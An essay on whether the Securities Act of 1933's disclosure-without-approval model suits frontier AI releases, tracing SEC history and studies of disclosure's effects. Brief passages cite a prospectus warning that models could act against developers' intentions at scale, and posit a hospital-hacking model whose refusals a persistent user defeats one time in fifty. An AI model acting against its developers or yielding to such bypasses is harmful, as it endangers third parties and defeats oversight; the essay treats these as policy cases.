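# Disclosure without approval for frontier AI releases: does the model of the Securities Act of 1933 carry over?

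## What is the difference between disclosure and merit review?

The Securities Act of 1933, the American federal law on selling new shares and bonds to the public, requires a company to publish the important facts about itself before it sells. Buyers then decide for themselves, and no federal official rules on whether the investment is a good one. Many American states went further and let an official refuse an offering as unfair or unsound. Lawyers call the federal approach disclosure and the states' approach merit review. Governments now face much the same choice over the most capable AI models. They can make developers publish what they know about a model's dangers and then let them release it, or make them wait for permission.

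### Who takes part in a public offering

A company can raise money by selling shares in itself, and its first sale to the general public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. The company, called the issuer, hires investment banks as underwriters to manage the sale. They ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, then recommend a price to the issuer. An independent auditor examines the company's accounts and signs an opinion on them. Most of the shares usually go first to funds and wealthy clients of the underwriters, and ordinary people buy in over the following days, once trading starts on an exchange. *Investing in an IPO*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that administers the Act, describes this process.

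AI developers now raise money this way too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its IPO on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the company's registration statement effective the same day. A company must file this document with the agency before selling shares, and the main part, the prospectus, goes to buyers.

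Buyers need a prospectus because the seller knows the business better than they do. A newly public company usually has no history of public reports, so the prospectus is often the only place to find what a buyer needs to know. The people who might advise the buyer have interests of their own. Louis Brandeis, then a reforming lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, made this point in *Other People's Money* in 1913. He wrote that small investors relied almost entirely on their banker's judgment, while the banker earned a higher commission for selling a weaker security. He described a banker who defended a large fee by saying that many people had to share it. One was the president of a local bank, who got $10,000 of stock "to teach him not to shrug his shoulders" if a customer asked about the company.

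### One mine under two systems

Dry Creek Mining, an invented company, owns a claim beside a working silver mine. It has drilled no holes and wants to raise $5 million from the public. Its promoters, the people who set it up, paid $20,000 for the claim and gave themselves 40 percent of the shares in exchange for it. Thirty cents of every dollar raised will go to the salesmen. The company's own geologist puts the chance of finding ore worth mining at one in twenty. The prospectus states all of this plainly.

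Under a disclosure regime, Dry Creek may sell. Harold Neff, who ran the SEC division that wrote the registration forms, told an audience of miners in *Registration of Mining Securities under the Securities Act of 1933* (Neff, 1937) that the law required only "that the terms of the gamble be fully disclosed". He said it set no requirement for the odds, and the SEC would be abusing its authority if it tried to block speculative shares. Landis (1936), a drafter of the Act who by then chaired the SEC, had made a similar point to miners a year earlier, saying that the Act did not limit what promoters took for themselves as long as they disclosed it clearly. The position was the same thirty years later, when Worthy (1967), in *The Role of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Mine Financing*, told another mining conference that even "apparently unsound issues" could be sold if the company told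 the whole truth.

Dry Creek may not misrepresent the facts. Edmund Worthy, also an SEC official, recalled a company whose land lay just south of the Homestake mine in South Dakota. Its registration statement included a map with two parallel lines running through Homestake's property and the company's. The map labelled the lines as the trend of the ore body and credited them to a government geological survey. At the hearing, it emerged that no survey publication showed this. Expert witnesses added that the ore, if it kept to its course, would pass east of the company's land. The company would have broken no rule if it had filed an accurate map of the same worthless land.

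Under merit review, Dry Creek has a second problem that full disclosure does not solve. *The Future of California's Blue Sky Law* (Maynard, 1997) describes the test that California had applied since 1913, in which an official decides whether the terms of an offering are "fair, just and equitable" to investors. An official who saw 40 percent of a company go to its promoters for a $20,000 claim could well refuse permission. Maynard notes that the official can also force changes in the price, the number of shares and the way the company sells them, so Dry Creek's promoters might get permission by giving up most of their stock.

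State securities laws are called blue sky laws, after a 1917 Supreme Court opinion about schemes backed by nothing more than so many feet of "blue sky". Kansas passed the first in 1911, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. State officials used their power to refuse securities. Kennedy (1934), speaking in Boston as SEC chairman, reported that Massachusetts had barred securities with a face value of about $204 million in a single year.

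Disclosure and merit review overlap in two ways. States with merit review generally demanded full disclosure as well as an official's judgment. Under a disclosure regime, SEC staff may still read the registration statement and ask for changes, and they will not declare it effective if they have reason to think it materially wrong or incomplete. They check the document but do not judge whether Dry Creek is worth anything, so "disclosure without approval" means without approval of the thing on sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulatory body "has approved or disapproved of these securities", followed by a warning that to claim otherwise is a crime.

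### Why the buyer decides

Brandeis gave disclosure regulation its slogan, "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". His own proposal was narrower: bankers should print their commissions on every advertisement for a security. He expected investors to refuse to buy when the fee was excessive, which would force bankers to charge less. He thought this had just happened in London, where the public had taken only about a tenth of nine new issues, apparently because it resented the middlemen's cut. In his view, the law did not need to fix the fee, and it "should not seek to prevent investors from making bad bargains". He compared his proposal to the federal food law of his day, which required manufacturers to list ingredients but did not guarantee quality or price.

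He also set two conditions that people who quote the slogan tend to leave out. The facts had to appear in "good, large type" on the notice that invited the investor to buy, and the investor must not be able to waive the right to them. Filing the facts only with an official would be about as useful as a food law under which the manufacturer sent the list of ingredients to a government department and left the label blank. Britain had tried a weaker version, which he thought largely failed because companies filed the facts only with a public official and investors could sign their protection away.

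According to the usual history, the young lawyers behind the 1933 Act took their inspiration from Brandeis. Platt (2024), in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*, calls this account one of the defining narratives of the modern regulatory state. President Franklin Roosevelt's request to Congress fits the account. Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, observed that the public had suffered severe losses despite many state laws. He ruled out federal approval, saying the government should do nothing that anyone might take as a guarantee that a security was sound. He proposed instead to add to the old rule of *caveat emptor*, let the buyer beware, "the further doctrine 'let the seller also beware.'" The seller would carry the burden of telling the whole truth, and the law would interfere as little as possible with honest business.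 When he signed the Act, Roosevelt called it "no insurance against errors of judgment", words that Kennedy later quoted.

Disclosure had a political rationale as well as a practical one. Landis traced the Act to the democratic assumption that "the safety of the people lies with the people", and concluded that each person should decide whether to part with their own money. Roosevelt (1933), in *White House Statement on Securities Legislation*, issued on the day of the message, said the plan was "to protect the public by informing the investor". This approach depends on the public and the investors being largely the same people. For securities they nearly are, since the person who loses money on Dry Creek is the person who could have read the prospectus.

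### What it means to release a model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, though laws define the threshold differently. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. There are two main ways to release a model. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build the model into their products. It can then watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. The developer can instead post the weights for anyone to download. Copies then run on machines it does not control, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Many models are also used inside the company before any release, which is called internal deployment.

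Anthropic's prospectus is a convenient list of the severe harms people fear, since a company selling shares has a legal reason to describe the risks thoroughly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out the main ones. Criminals or hostile states could use models to write malware and attack infrastructure, and the company warns that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Models could also take harmful actions against their developer's intentions, "independently and at scale without human intervention". The company adds that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

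Most of the people harmed by such events would be neither customers nor shareholders. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used a chatbot. This is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, and a prospectus is not written for them. Chakravorti (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. By his account, nearly a third of the filing concerns risk, and it treats each harm as a possible cost to the company. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how the products could harm everyone else. Chakravorti is promoting his own register of AI harms, and the examples he takes from it, such as a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, are mostly far from catastrophic, but he is right that a prospectus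 is written for investors.

Suppose that, in place of Dry Creek, we have an AI model that its developer's tests show is better than most professionals at breaking into hospital software. The model refuses when a user asks outright, but a persistent user gets past the refusal about one time in fifty. The developer reports all of this in a transparency report, the document that describes a model's capabilities, limits and risks at release. Under a disclosure regime, the developer may release the model the same day it publishes the report. Under merit review, an official reads the same findings, perhaps arranged as a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), and can block the release. The official could also negotiate, as a state securities commissioner might, and allow vetted customers to use the model through an app while forbidding the release of the weights.

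The comparison is weak in one respect, because the people a model might harm are not always the ones who decide whether to buy it. A buyer who reads Dry Creek's prospectus can decline to invest, and if she does invest, she can lose no more than she paid. A security firm that reads the transparency report may want the model more, because its business is finding flaws in software. The hospital's patients can also read the report, but they have no purchase to refuse, and there is no limit to what they might lose.

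### Three meanings of "work"

Legislators are still debating whether frontier developers should have to publish safety information but be free to release their models without approval. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) chose publication. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly described transparency as its means of securing safety and accountability, and called it much narrower than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before. Whether such a law works depends on what one expects it to do, and the history of securities regulation shows how widely those expectations can differ.

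In *The Disclosure Philosophy*, Ray Garrett (1975), then chairman of the SEC, defended the federal system by arguing that disclosure let investors make "informed and intelligent choices", discouraged "hanky-panky on the part of corporate management", and built confidence in the market. In the same speech he acknowledged that investors had lost well over $500 billion in market value since 1972. He still judged the record adequate, because people had known what they were buying and the government had "never promised anyone a rose garden". He was defending his own agency, but his reasoning is sound if the goal is informed choice. Someone who had expected the law to prevent losses would have taken the same figures as evidence that it had failed.

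In the most modest sense, disclosure works for AI if it leads to better-informed choices. A hospital picking software, an insurer setting a premium or a legislator drafting a bill would decide with a more accurate picture of the model. One could test this by checking whether anybody reads the reports and acts on them.

A more ambitious reading is that disclosure leads developers to act more safely. A company might test more carefully, or hold a model back, to avoid having to publish something embarrassing. Brandeis expected something close to this from the bankers. It could happen even if hardly anyone read the documents, so long as the company feared that someone would.

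The most demanding reading requires that the law lead to fewer disasters, such as crippled hospitals and engineered epidemics, than there would have been without it. This is also the hardest reading to check, because the worst AI harms are expected to be rare, whereas ordinary investment losses are common enough to count. A decade without such harms would be weak evidence that the law had prevented any.

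Success on one reading does not guarantee success on the others. A fully candid report on the hospital-hacking model would inform everyone who read it, but the attack could still happen. A developer might quietly remove a dangerous capability to avoid having to describe it, which would make people safer but no better informed. Merit review aims directly at success on the third reading, but refusing a model prevents a disaster only if that model would have caused one and the attacker does not get an equally capable model some other way.

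## How did the Securities Act of 1933 work, on paper and in practice?

On paper, a company that told the truth could start selling its securities twenty days after it filed, without any official's approval. In practice, most companies first had to revise the filing until government staff were satisfied, and this often took longer than twenty days.

### The choice in Congress

Congress came close to adopting merit review. Houston Thompson, who had served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote the first bill and modelled it on the blue sky laws, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. According to Platt, the bill would have let the government choose which companies could issue securities, based on the merits of their businesses. The Senate approved it, but in the House, Sam Rayburn of Texas asked the White House for an alternative. His request reached Felix Frankfurter,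 a Harvard law professor and a follower of Brandeis. Frankfurter brought in Landis, then a young colleague at Harvard, and the lawyers Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran.

The drafters modeled the bill on British company law. The House committee defended its liability sections by pointing to similar safeguards in the English Companies Act of 1929. The bill also had American sources. Landis, in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, traced it to the states' experience and to a committee that had supervised new securities during the First World War. That committee's work had led to an earlier bill in Congress with much the same outline.

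Cost was one argument for requiring disclosure rather than government approval. Representative Wolverton told the House that judging securities would take "a vast and extensive bureau of investigation" to appraise property and guess which patents would prove useful. At a Senate hearing, Senator Reynolds asked whether the government could hire five or six hundred accountants to check companies' figures. The accountants' representative replied that Washington would need more buildings to house them. Reynolds said, "Then we had better not pass this bill at all." Congress left the job of checking companies' figures to private auditors.

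### What the statute required

The *Securities Act of 1933* (U.S. Congress, 1933) rested on section 5, which barred anyone from using the mails or interstate commerce to sell a security to the public unless a registration statement was in effect for it. The seller also had to get a prospectus to the buyer with the security or before it.

Section 7 of the Act and Schedule A, a list of 32 items at the end, set out what the registration statement had to contain. Many of the items concerned who would get the money. Dry Creek, the invented mine with no drill holes, would have had to report what its promoters received and what they gave in return, the salesmen's commissions, and any director's interest in the claim. It would also have needed accounts certified by an independent accountant. Schedule A did not require the odds of finding ore, though the agency could add requirements by rule. A company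 could keep part of a contract secret if the agency agreed that publication would make the contract less valuable and that investors did not need to see it.

Section 8 set the timetable. A statement took effect on the twentieth day after filing unless the agency, at first the FTC, stepped in. It had three ways to do so:

- **Refusal order.** Before the twentieth day, the agency could block a statement that was plainly incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect, meaning one important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. It had to notify the company within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing.
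- **Stop order.** At any time, even after sales had begun, the agency could suspend a statement that contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact. The company again had a right to a hearing, and the order ended once it had made the corrections.
- **Examination.** To decide whether to issue a stop order, the agency could demand the company's books and question its officers under oath. Obstruction was itself a ground for a stop order.

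All three concern the accuracy of the document. An accurate statement about a hopeless mine would take effect on the twentieth day like any other. Section 23 banned any claim of official approval, with up to five years in prison for a wilful breach, and provided that a statement taking effect did not mean it had been found true. The Act also let buyers sue over false statements (section 11) and left state securities laws in force (section 18). Dry Creek could therefore meet the federal requirements and still be rejected in a state with merit review.

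Congress expected the agency to do little in the twenty days. Platt quotes committee reports that describe a "preliminary check-up" for obvious faults. William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC, predicted in 1933 that the check "cannot but be superficial". Landis had drafted section 8 with such a limited check in mind. Underwriters needed to sell when the market was right, so he wanted time to run "in favor of the registrant" if officials did nothing.

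### Baldwin Bane's letters

The FTC's registration section opened on 7 July 1933. Platt uses archives, oral histories and newspapers to reconstruct what happened next, which he argues mattered more than the statute. Accounts put the first batch of filings at anywhere from 24 to more than 100. Baldwin Bane, who ran the new securities division, had about a dozen people to read them, all borrowed from other parts of the agency. Neither they nor Bane had done this kind of work before. Bane had spent fourteen years at the FTC on matters such as false advertising and price fixing.

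The staff reported that every filing was materially deficient and recommended formal proceedings against all of them. Bane had the staff write to the companies instead. These letters, which became known as deficiency letters, listed the apparent faults and invited each company to correct them, with an implicit threat of formal action if it refused.

A registration statement took effect twenty days after filing, so by the time the staff had read it and written a letter, the company might have only a few days left to correct it. Bane found a way round this in section 8, under which an amendment normally restarted the twenty days. Staff invited companies to file a trivial change straight away, called a delaying amendment, and to work on the real corrections afterwards. Once the staff were satisfied, the agency could "accelerate" the statement, letting it take effect without another full wait.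 Bane had asked Congress for this power while the bill was pending, and Congress had refused. He used it anyway, and Congress added it to the Act in 1940.

Formally, all of this was voluntary. According to a 1939 SEC speech, a registration statement took effect on the twentieth day unless "the Commission or the registrant" extended the period. A company could in principle ignore the letter and start selling on schedule, but it would be using a statement that the government had told it was defective, and it would risk a stop order and lawsuits from buyers.

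Bane thought the letters were a kindness, because an agency that noticed a fault, kept quiet and then prosecuted would be laying a trap for inexperienced companies. Stop-order hearings were public, and the publicity could ruin an offering even if the mistake was innocent. Platt answers this well by pointing out that the agency never had enough people to bring a hundred cases. Without the letters, it might have pursued the five or ten worst filings and left most companies alone.

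### How many companies got letters, and how long they waited

The letters soon became routine. Bane told Congress in 1952 that more than 96 percent of the registration statements that took effect between 1946 and 1951 had drawn one. The share may have been a little lower before the war, since a 1941 book on administrative procedure put it at four-fifths or more. A study of 171 filings by alcohol companies between 1933 and 1937 found that none had taken effect without an amendment.

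Many of the faults were minor, although the statute let the agency act only on material ones. Jerome Frank, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, reportedly said he had told the staff to "ease up on picayune deficiencies" but could not make them do it. Adolf Berle, a law professor and adviser to Roosevelt, wrote in 1937 that if nearly every applicant got a letter, either the applicants were all knaves or fools, or the law was too obscure to understand. The staff grew from Bane's dozen to 60 by the end of 1933 and to 175 by 1952, so Congress was funding something like the bureau it had said it did not want.

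The evidence on delay is more mixed. Platt calls the twenty-day period a dead letter, which fits some years better than others. The median time from filing to effectiveness was 30.5 days in 1945 and 29 days in 1946, according to Platt. But the SEC put the average at about 20 days in 1954, so most companies probably did not face long delays that year. Waits had grown again by 1959, when fewer than a quarter of statements took effect within 20 days. Time's *Government 25 Years Agrowing* reported that the wait had reached 45 days that September, after a year in which registrations rose by a third. The delay seems to have depended heavily on how much the staff had to read.

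Few registrations failed outright. Of 32,312 registration statements filed between 1955 and 1971, the SEC issued stop orders against 66, and companies withdrew another 546 after receiving comments, which together make up less than 2 percent. Withdrawals were more prominent in the Act's early years. By 1936 companies had withdrawn about $300 million of offerings, more than three times the amount blocked by formal orders. Some companies had probably realised that nobody would buy once investors could read the full facts in the prospectus, which is how a disclosure law is supposed to work. Others may have tired of the correspondence, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

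A company also could not always avoid a stop order by withdrawing its registration statement. In *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the company had asked to withdraw its statement before it took effect and argued that the SEC could no longer issue a stop order. A federal appeals court upheld the order.

### Did the letters turn into merit review?

Platt argues that they sometimes did. His best evidence concerns acceleration. In the 1940s and 1950s, the SEC refused to accelerate offerings with certain terms, even when the company had fully disclosed them. These terms included a promise to protect directors from the cost of lawsuits under the Act and an arrangement that let a selling shareholder pay less than a fair share of the registration expenses. More recently, staff also refused to accelerate offerings by companies that required shareholders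 to settle disputes by arbitration. Platt also cites a 2023 press report that some cryptocurrency companies apparently received so many rounds of comments that the process lasted more than a year.

In these cases, officials used delay to discourage things that the law allowed. Most of the cases concern only the terms between a company and its investors. The cryptocurrency companies are the only ones that may have waited because officials disliked the business itself. Neff, Landis and Worthy all told mining audiences that the Act permitted any honestly described gamble, and Platt's examples do not contradict them. Dry Creek would probably have received a long letter about its map and accounts, and then sold its shares.

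Platt's larger claim is that the letters changed the character of the law. On the usual account, Congress chose Brandeis's approach, in which the government sets rules for business and keeps its distance. Platt thinks the practice ended up closer to the National Industrial Recovery Act, also passed in 1933, under which government and trade associations wrote codes of conduct for whole industries. Some evidence supports this. Agency staff worked out many of the disclosure rules privately with a small circle of lawyers and accountants, and the SEC did not publish the letters until 2004. Berle complained that the big Wall Street law firms were collecting twice their usual fees because only they knew how to get a client through review. But the letters mostly settled what a company had to disclose, while planners of the recovery-law kind wanted government and business to set wages and production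 together.

The usual account is also more accurate about the law than Platt allows. Section 8 already let the agency consent to an amendment without restarting the waiting period, so the drafters must have imagined some cooperation over corrections. Companies took the letters seriously because the statute backed them with a ban on unregistered sales and with formal orders. Platt accepts that the system could not have existed without these provisions.

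His most relevant point, that the drafters tried to limit delay and failed, is convincing. Landis had written the twenty-day rule, then helped run an agency that routinely bypassed it. He later called the letters an "extra-legal development", but also said he doubted that the Act would have survived without Bane.

### Reports after the sale

The 1933 Act focused on the sale of new securities. A company that used the same prospectus for more than thirteen months had to update it, but once the sale was over it had no continuing duty to report. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created that duty for companies whose securities traded on an exchange, requiring them to file annual and other regular reports. The 1934 Act also set up the SEC, which took over the FTC's work on new offerings.

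The SEC's staff also reviewed these reports and sent letters about them, but they had much less leverage than they did over offerings, because a company filing an annual report has already sold its shares and doesn't need to wait for the staff to finish. Bane admitted in 1952 that the staff had fallen behind on the regular reports because offerings had a time limit and the reports did not. Since 2002, Congress has required the SEC to review every reporting company at least once every three years.

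### Review today

The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes a system similar to the one Bane knew, but less exhaustive. Staff choose which filings to review and may read the whole document, only the accounts, or the passages on a single issue. They finish many reviews without making any comments. When they do comment, the company replies point by point, amends the filing if necessary, and can ask more senior officials to reconsider. It then asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. The SEC stresses that a review does not guarantee the document is accurate.

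This process has little to do with the statutory timetable. An SEC audit found that in 1996 and 1997 the staff sent comments within their 30-day target in about 88 percent of full reviews, but that target was ten days longer than the statute's waiting period. When a filing is bad enough, staff also tell the company that they will not start the review until it has fixed the problems, as the SEC explained in *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

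Companies can still take the route Landis designed, and a few did so in the autumn of 2025. A government shutdown had sent home more than 90 percent of the SEC's staff, Carrier Management (2025) reported, and the agency had stopped processing new offerings. MapLight, a biotech company, filed on 6 October without the usual delaying amendment, waited twenty days and sold its shares. IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* counted eight companies that had dropped the amendment. They were a small minority, since companies submitted more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown*.

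MapLight is also a poor example of a company selling without review. It had made its filing public on 19 September, before the shutdown, and *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) infers that the staff probably had few comments left, if any. MapLight's law firm, Cooley, still thought the event unusual enough to celebrate in *Historic IPO(s) Price During Government Shutdown*.

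Carrier Management described the twenty-day route as a way to list "without regulatory approval", and Time wrote in 1959 of registrations that the SEC "approved". Both phrases are legally wrong, because under section 23 an effective registration is not an approval. But they describe the company's experience fairly accurately, since it cannot easily sell its securities until the SEC staff have finished their review.

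So a legislator who wants a Securities Act for AI has to decide which version to copy. Under the statute as written, the developer of the hospital-hacking model would file its transparency report and could release the model on the twentieth day, unless an official opened a formal case against the report. Under the system that Bane built, staff would first write to the developer, perhaps to ask how it had measured the one-in-fifty failure rate or why it had left out a test that went badly. The developer would answer, revise the report and wait. The staff would have no power to rule that the model was too dangerous, but a company racing a competitor might remove a capability they kept asking about just to end the correspondence.

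## Did disclosure serve investors better than merit review?

Disclosure probably served investors better than merit review, though the evidence is thin. Shareholders seem to have gained when Congress extended mandatory disclosure to a new group of companies in 1964. When states added merit review to disclosure, buyers of new stocks took slightly less risk but earned no higher returns. Economists still disagree about whether the 1933 Act itself benefited investors.

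### New issues before and after 1933

The economist George Stigler started the debate with a test in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). The staff of an SEC study had proposed tougher entry requirements for brokers, based on little more than four firms that had got into trouble. Stigler objected that any group of 100,000 people will include some crooks. He thought the SEC should have checked whether its existing rules had helped anyone, and he set out to show how.

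He took new industrial stock issues above $2.5 million from 1923 to 1928, and above $5 million from 1949 to 1955, and followed their prices for five years. His sample included roughly 85 common stocks from the 1920s and 47 from the later period. To allow for booms and slumps, he divided the ratio of each stock's later price to its starting price by the same ratio for the whole market. A stock that rose from $20 to $30 while the market rose 68.5 percent counted as a loss of about a tenth.

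In both periods, the average new stock had lost about 18 percent against the market after a year. After four years, stocks from the later period stood at about 72 percent of their issue price relative to the market, compared with 53 percent for those from the 1920s. Stigler attributed the gap to the issues of 1928, which made up a third of his earlier sample and were barely established when the Depression began. He also thought the one-year figure mattered most for speculative stocks. He had "grave doubts" that, after counting the costs of regulation, the SEC "has saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar".

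Stigler's tables contained many arithmetical errors. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year, and Joel Seligman, a legal scholar who defends compulsory disclosure, has recounted the exchange. After correcting the errors, Friend and Herman found that the later stocks did better on average in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation showed them doing better in four. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the corrected figures tend to favour the SEC.

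Seligman also complains that Stigler did not match stocks for their sensitivity to market swings and that he left out dividends. The first complaint is fair. The second probably supports Stigler's case. He had checked a few years of issues and found that dividends made up more of the return in the 1920s, so leaving them out makes the SEC years look better than they were.

Stigler's most interesting result was that new stocks performed much more alike in the 1950s than in the 1920s, when some soared and others collapsed. For the first year after issue, the standard deviation (how widely results scatter around their average) fell from about 44 points in the 1920s to 24 in the 1950s. Stigler suspected that the SEC had simply kept young companies out of the market. Of 53 common stock issues from 1923 to 1927, 38 came from companies less than three years old, compared with six of 26 from 1949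 to 1954.

Friend and Herman offered a more favorable explanation: buyers who know more at the start get fewer surprises later, and they may avoid a risky stock once they have read a plain description of the risk. Seligman adds that Stigler himself wrote in 1961 that a wide spread of prices was a measure of ignorance in a market. That is a good debating point, but the analogy is loose because the 1961 article was about sellers charging different prices for the same goods.

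Price data alone cannot settle whether disclosure served investors better than merit review. If the Dry Creek mine had never come to market after 1933, the spread of outcomes would have narrowed a little, whether investors had read the prospectus and declined or the promoters had given up because registration cost too much. Investors gain in the first case, but in the second, those who wanted a high-risk stock lose the chance to buy this one.

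Later researchers confirmed the narrower spread but did not settle its cause. *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1984) describes a 1981 study by Gregg Jarrell with a sample that began in 1926. Jarrell found only small differences in performance before and after 1933, but fewer high-risk issues afterward. He concluded that the market of the late 1920s had not generally overpriced new stocks, which counts against the view that the Act rescued buyers from widespread fraud.

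Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, looked at abnormal returns, the part of a stock's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. She treated these as investors' forecasting errors and found them significantly less scattered after the Act. She also accounted for whether a company had sold stock before and whether an outside party had appraised it, since buyers of an unknown company have the most to learn from a prospectus. Where information was already easy to get, she found that investors' expectations had been reasonable even before the Act. Her results favour disclosure more than Stigler's do, but they concern how accurately buyers forecast returns, and more accurate forecasts do not necessarily mean higher returns.

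### Why the comparison settles so little

The Depression falls between the two periods in all of these studies. Writing in 2014 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Elizabeth de Fontenay points out that stocks became less volatile afterwards. Disclosure might have caused this, or the Depression might have wiped out the riskiest companies.

Hilke, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, found another problem at least as serious, which is that Stigler and Jarrell both wrongly treated the 1920s as a time before compulsory disclosure. The New York Stock Exchange had been tightening its demands on listed companies since about 1900. It began to require outside audits in 1928, and by the early 1930s a listing application had to cover 22 items. Railroads had filed public annual reports with their federal regulator since 1920, on a form that covered 591 areas of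 their operations and finances.

The states also had rules. Hilke compared the state laws in force in 1920 with the 1933 Act item by item and found that, with very few exceptions, several states already required whatever the Act later did. A company could avoid these laws by selling only in places such as New York, which had no such law at the time, but it would have given up a large part of the national market. So the studies compare one disclosure system with another, slightly larger one. Finding little difference between them does not show that disclosure is useless, since it may mean only that the Act added little to what was already required.

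In *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets*, Paul Mahoney and Jianping Mei studied the new federal filings that companies on the New York exchange made between 1933 and 1935. Trading volume, price movements, or the gap between bid and ask prices should change if a filing contains information new to traders. They found almost no sign of this. In another version of the paper, they found that the same kind of company saw unusual trading when it announced its earnings, but not when it made its first filing under the 1934 Act. The new facts in the filings were mostly about managers' pay and who owned the company.

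This work is careful, but it covers the companies that had the least left to reveal, because the exchange had required them to disclose information for years. The Act applied both to listed steel companies and to unlisted mines that sold their shares through commissioned salesmen, and these were in very different positions.

In a 2015 book, Mahoney called the idea that disclosure before the Act was inadequate "demonstrably wrong". Horton disagreed in *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* (2017), after reading 25 prospectuses that companies had given to buyers in the 1910s and 1920s. Some came from well-known companies, including Coca-Cola and the Aluminum Company of America, and many from smaller ones. The usual prospectus was a marketing document of three or four pages, while the Act would require 27 items of information. Horton also quotes a 1935 survey by the Twentieth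 Century Fund, which had found everything from fairly adequate accounts to "extravagant and unfounded promises" and "poetic references to climate conditions".

Twenty-five prospectuses is a small sample, and the missing facts might not have changed any investor's decision. But Horton directly examined what the prospectuses disclosed, the point in dispute, while the price studies offer only indirect evidence of it.

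Hilke and Horton may both be right. Hilke counted what companies had to tell state officials and exchanges, and Horton read what reached the buyer. A company could report a fact to a state commissioner and leave it out of the prospectus, as Brandeis had warned. Hilke replies that a few diligent traders who look up the file can move the price for everyone. That is plausible for a stock that trades every day, but much less so for a new issue, whose price the company and its bankers set before any trading.

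The best way around the problem would be to compare companies that the federal law affected with similar ones that it did not. A digest of research in the Cato Institute's *SEC Regulation* describes one attempt, by Avedian, Cronqvist and Weidenmier (2014). By their account, the main effect of the 1933 Act was to impose the New York exchange's standards on companies listed on regional exchanges. They found that investors did not value the regional companies any differently afterwards, but that the independence of those companies' boards, measured by whether most directors were neither officers nor officers' relatives, fell by 30 percent. The researchers think that companies had been using independent directors to reassure investors and stopped once the government provided that reassurance. If they are right, share prices could have stayed the same because a loss of voluntary safeguards offset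 a real benefit from the law.

### The test of 1964

A change in the law in 1964 allowed a better comparison. The reporting duty in the 1934 Act had left out many companies whose shares brokers traded directly with one another, or "over the counter". Congress extended the rules to the larger ones, which then had to register with the SEC, publish audited accounts, send shareholders detailed information before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades.

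*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) compares companies that the 1964 law affected to different degrees. Some over-the-counter companies had made no federal disclosures and now had to make all of them. Others already filed accounts and had to add only the shareholder information and insider reports. Companies on the New York and American exchanges had met all the requirements for thirty years, so the law changed nothing for them. The researchers collected prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies, largely from printed issues of *Barron's*, because no electronic record existed.

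In the weeks when the most affected companies announced that they had started to comply, their shares rose by about 3.5 percent more than one would otherwise expect. Companies made the announcement at different times, so a general rise in the market is an unlikely explanation.

Over the whole period from January 1963, before the bill, to November 1965, when investors knew which companies had registered, the most affected companies' stocks beat those of comparable exchange-listed companies by between 11.5 and 22.1 percent, depending on the statistical model. That gain was worth $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars to shareholders in the sample. The researchers detected no such advantage over the following year, when there was no fresh news about the law. This makes it less likely that the earlier gain came from a generally good decade for over-the-counter stocks.

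The larger estimate is less certain. Before adjustment, the affected companies did better than the exchange-listed ones, but not by enough to rule out chance. The gap became statistically significant only after adjustment for company size and other traits known to affect returns. The 3.5 percent result does not depend on these adjustments, nor does the finding that the most affected companies beat other over-the-counter companies.

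Greenstone and colleagues suggest that publishing accounts made companies worth more because managers had been wasting or pocketing some of the profits, and disclosure made this harder to get away with. Brandeis had hoped disclosure would restrain bankers in much the same way. Consistent with this explanation, the affected companies' sales and income grew faster than those of exchange-listed companies between 1962 and 1966. The researchers acknowledge that some or all of the gain may have been a transfer to shareholders of money that insiders had previously taken, which would still benefit outside investors.

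The strongest evidence for disclosure concerns ongoing reports by companies whose shares were already trading. It does not directly test prospectuses for new offerings, the part of the system that most resembles a report published at a model's release.

Not every later extension went so well. Greenstone and colleagues describe a study by Bushee and Leuz of what happened in 1999, when the same requirements were extended to much smaller companies. Many of these companies left the market that imposed the rules, and the decision to leave was associated with a 6 to 25 percent fall in the company's value. The average company in that study was worth about $9 million. The average company that the 1964 law newly subjected to every requirement was worth about $280 million in comparable dollars, and could presumably bear the cost of lawyers and auditors more easily.

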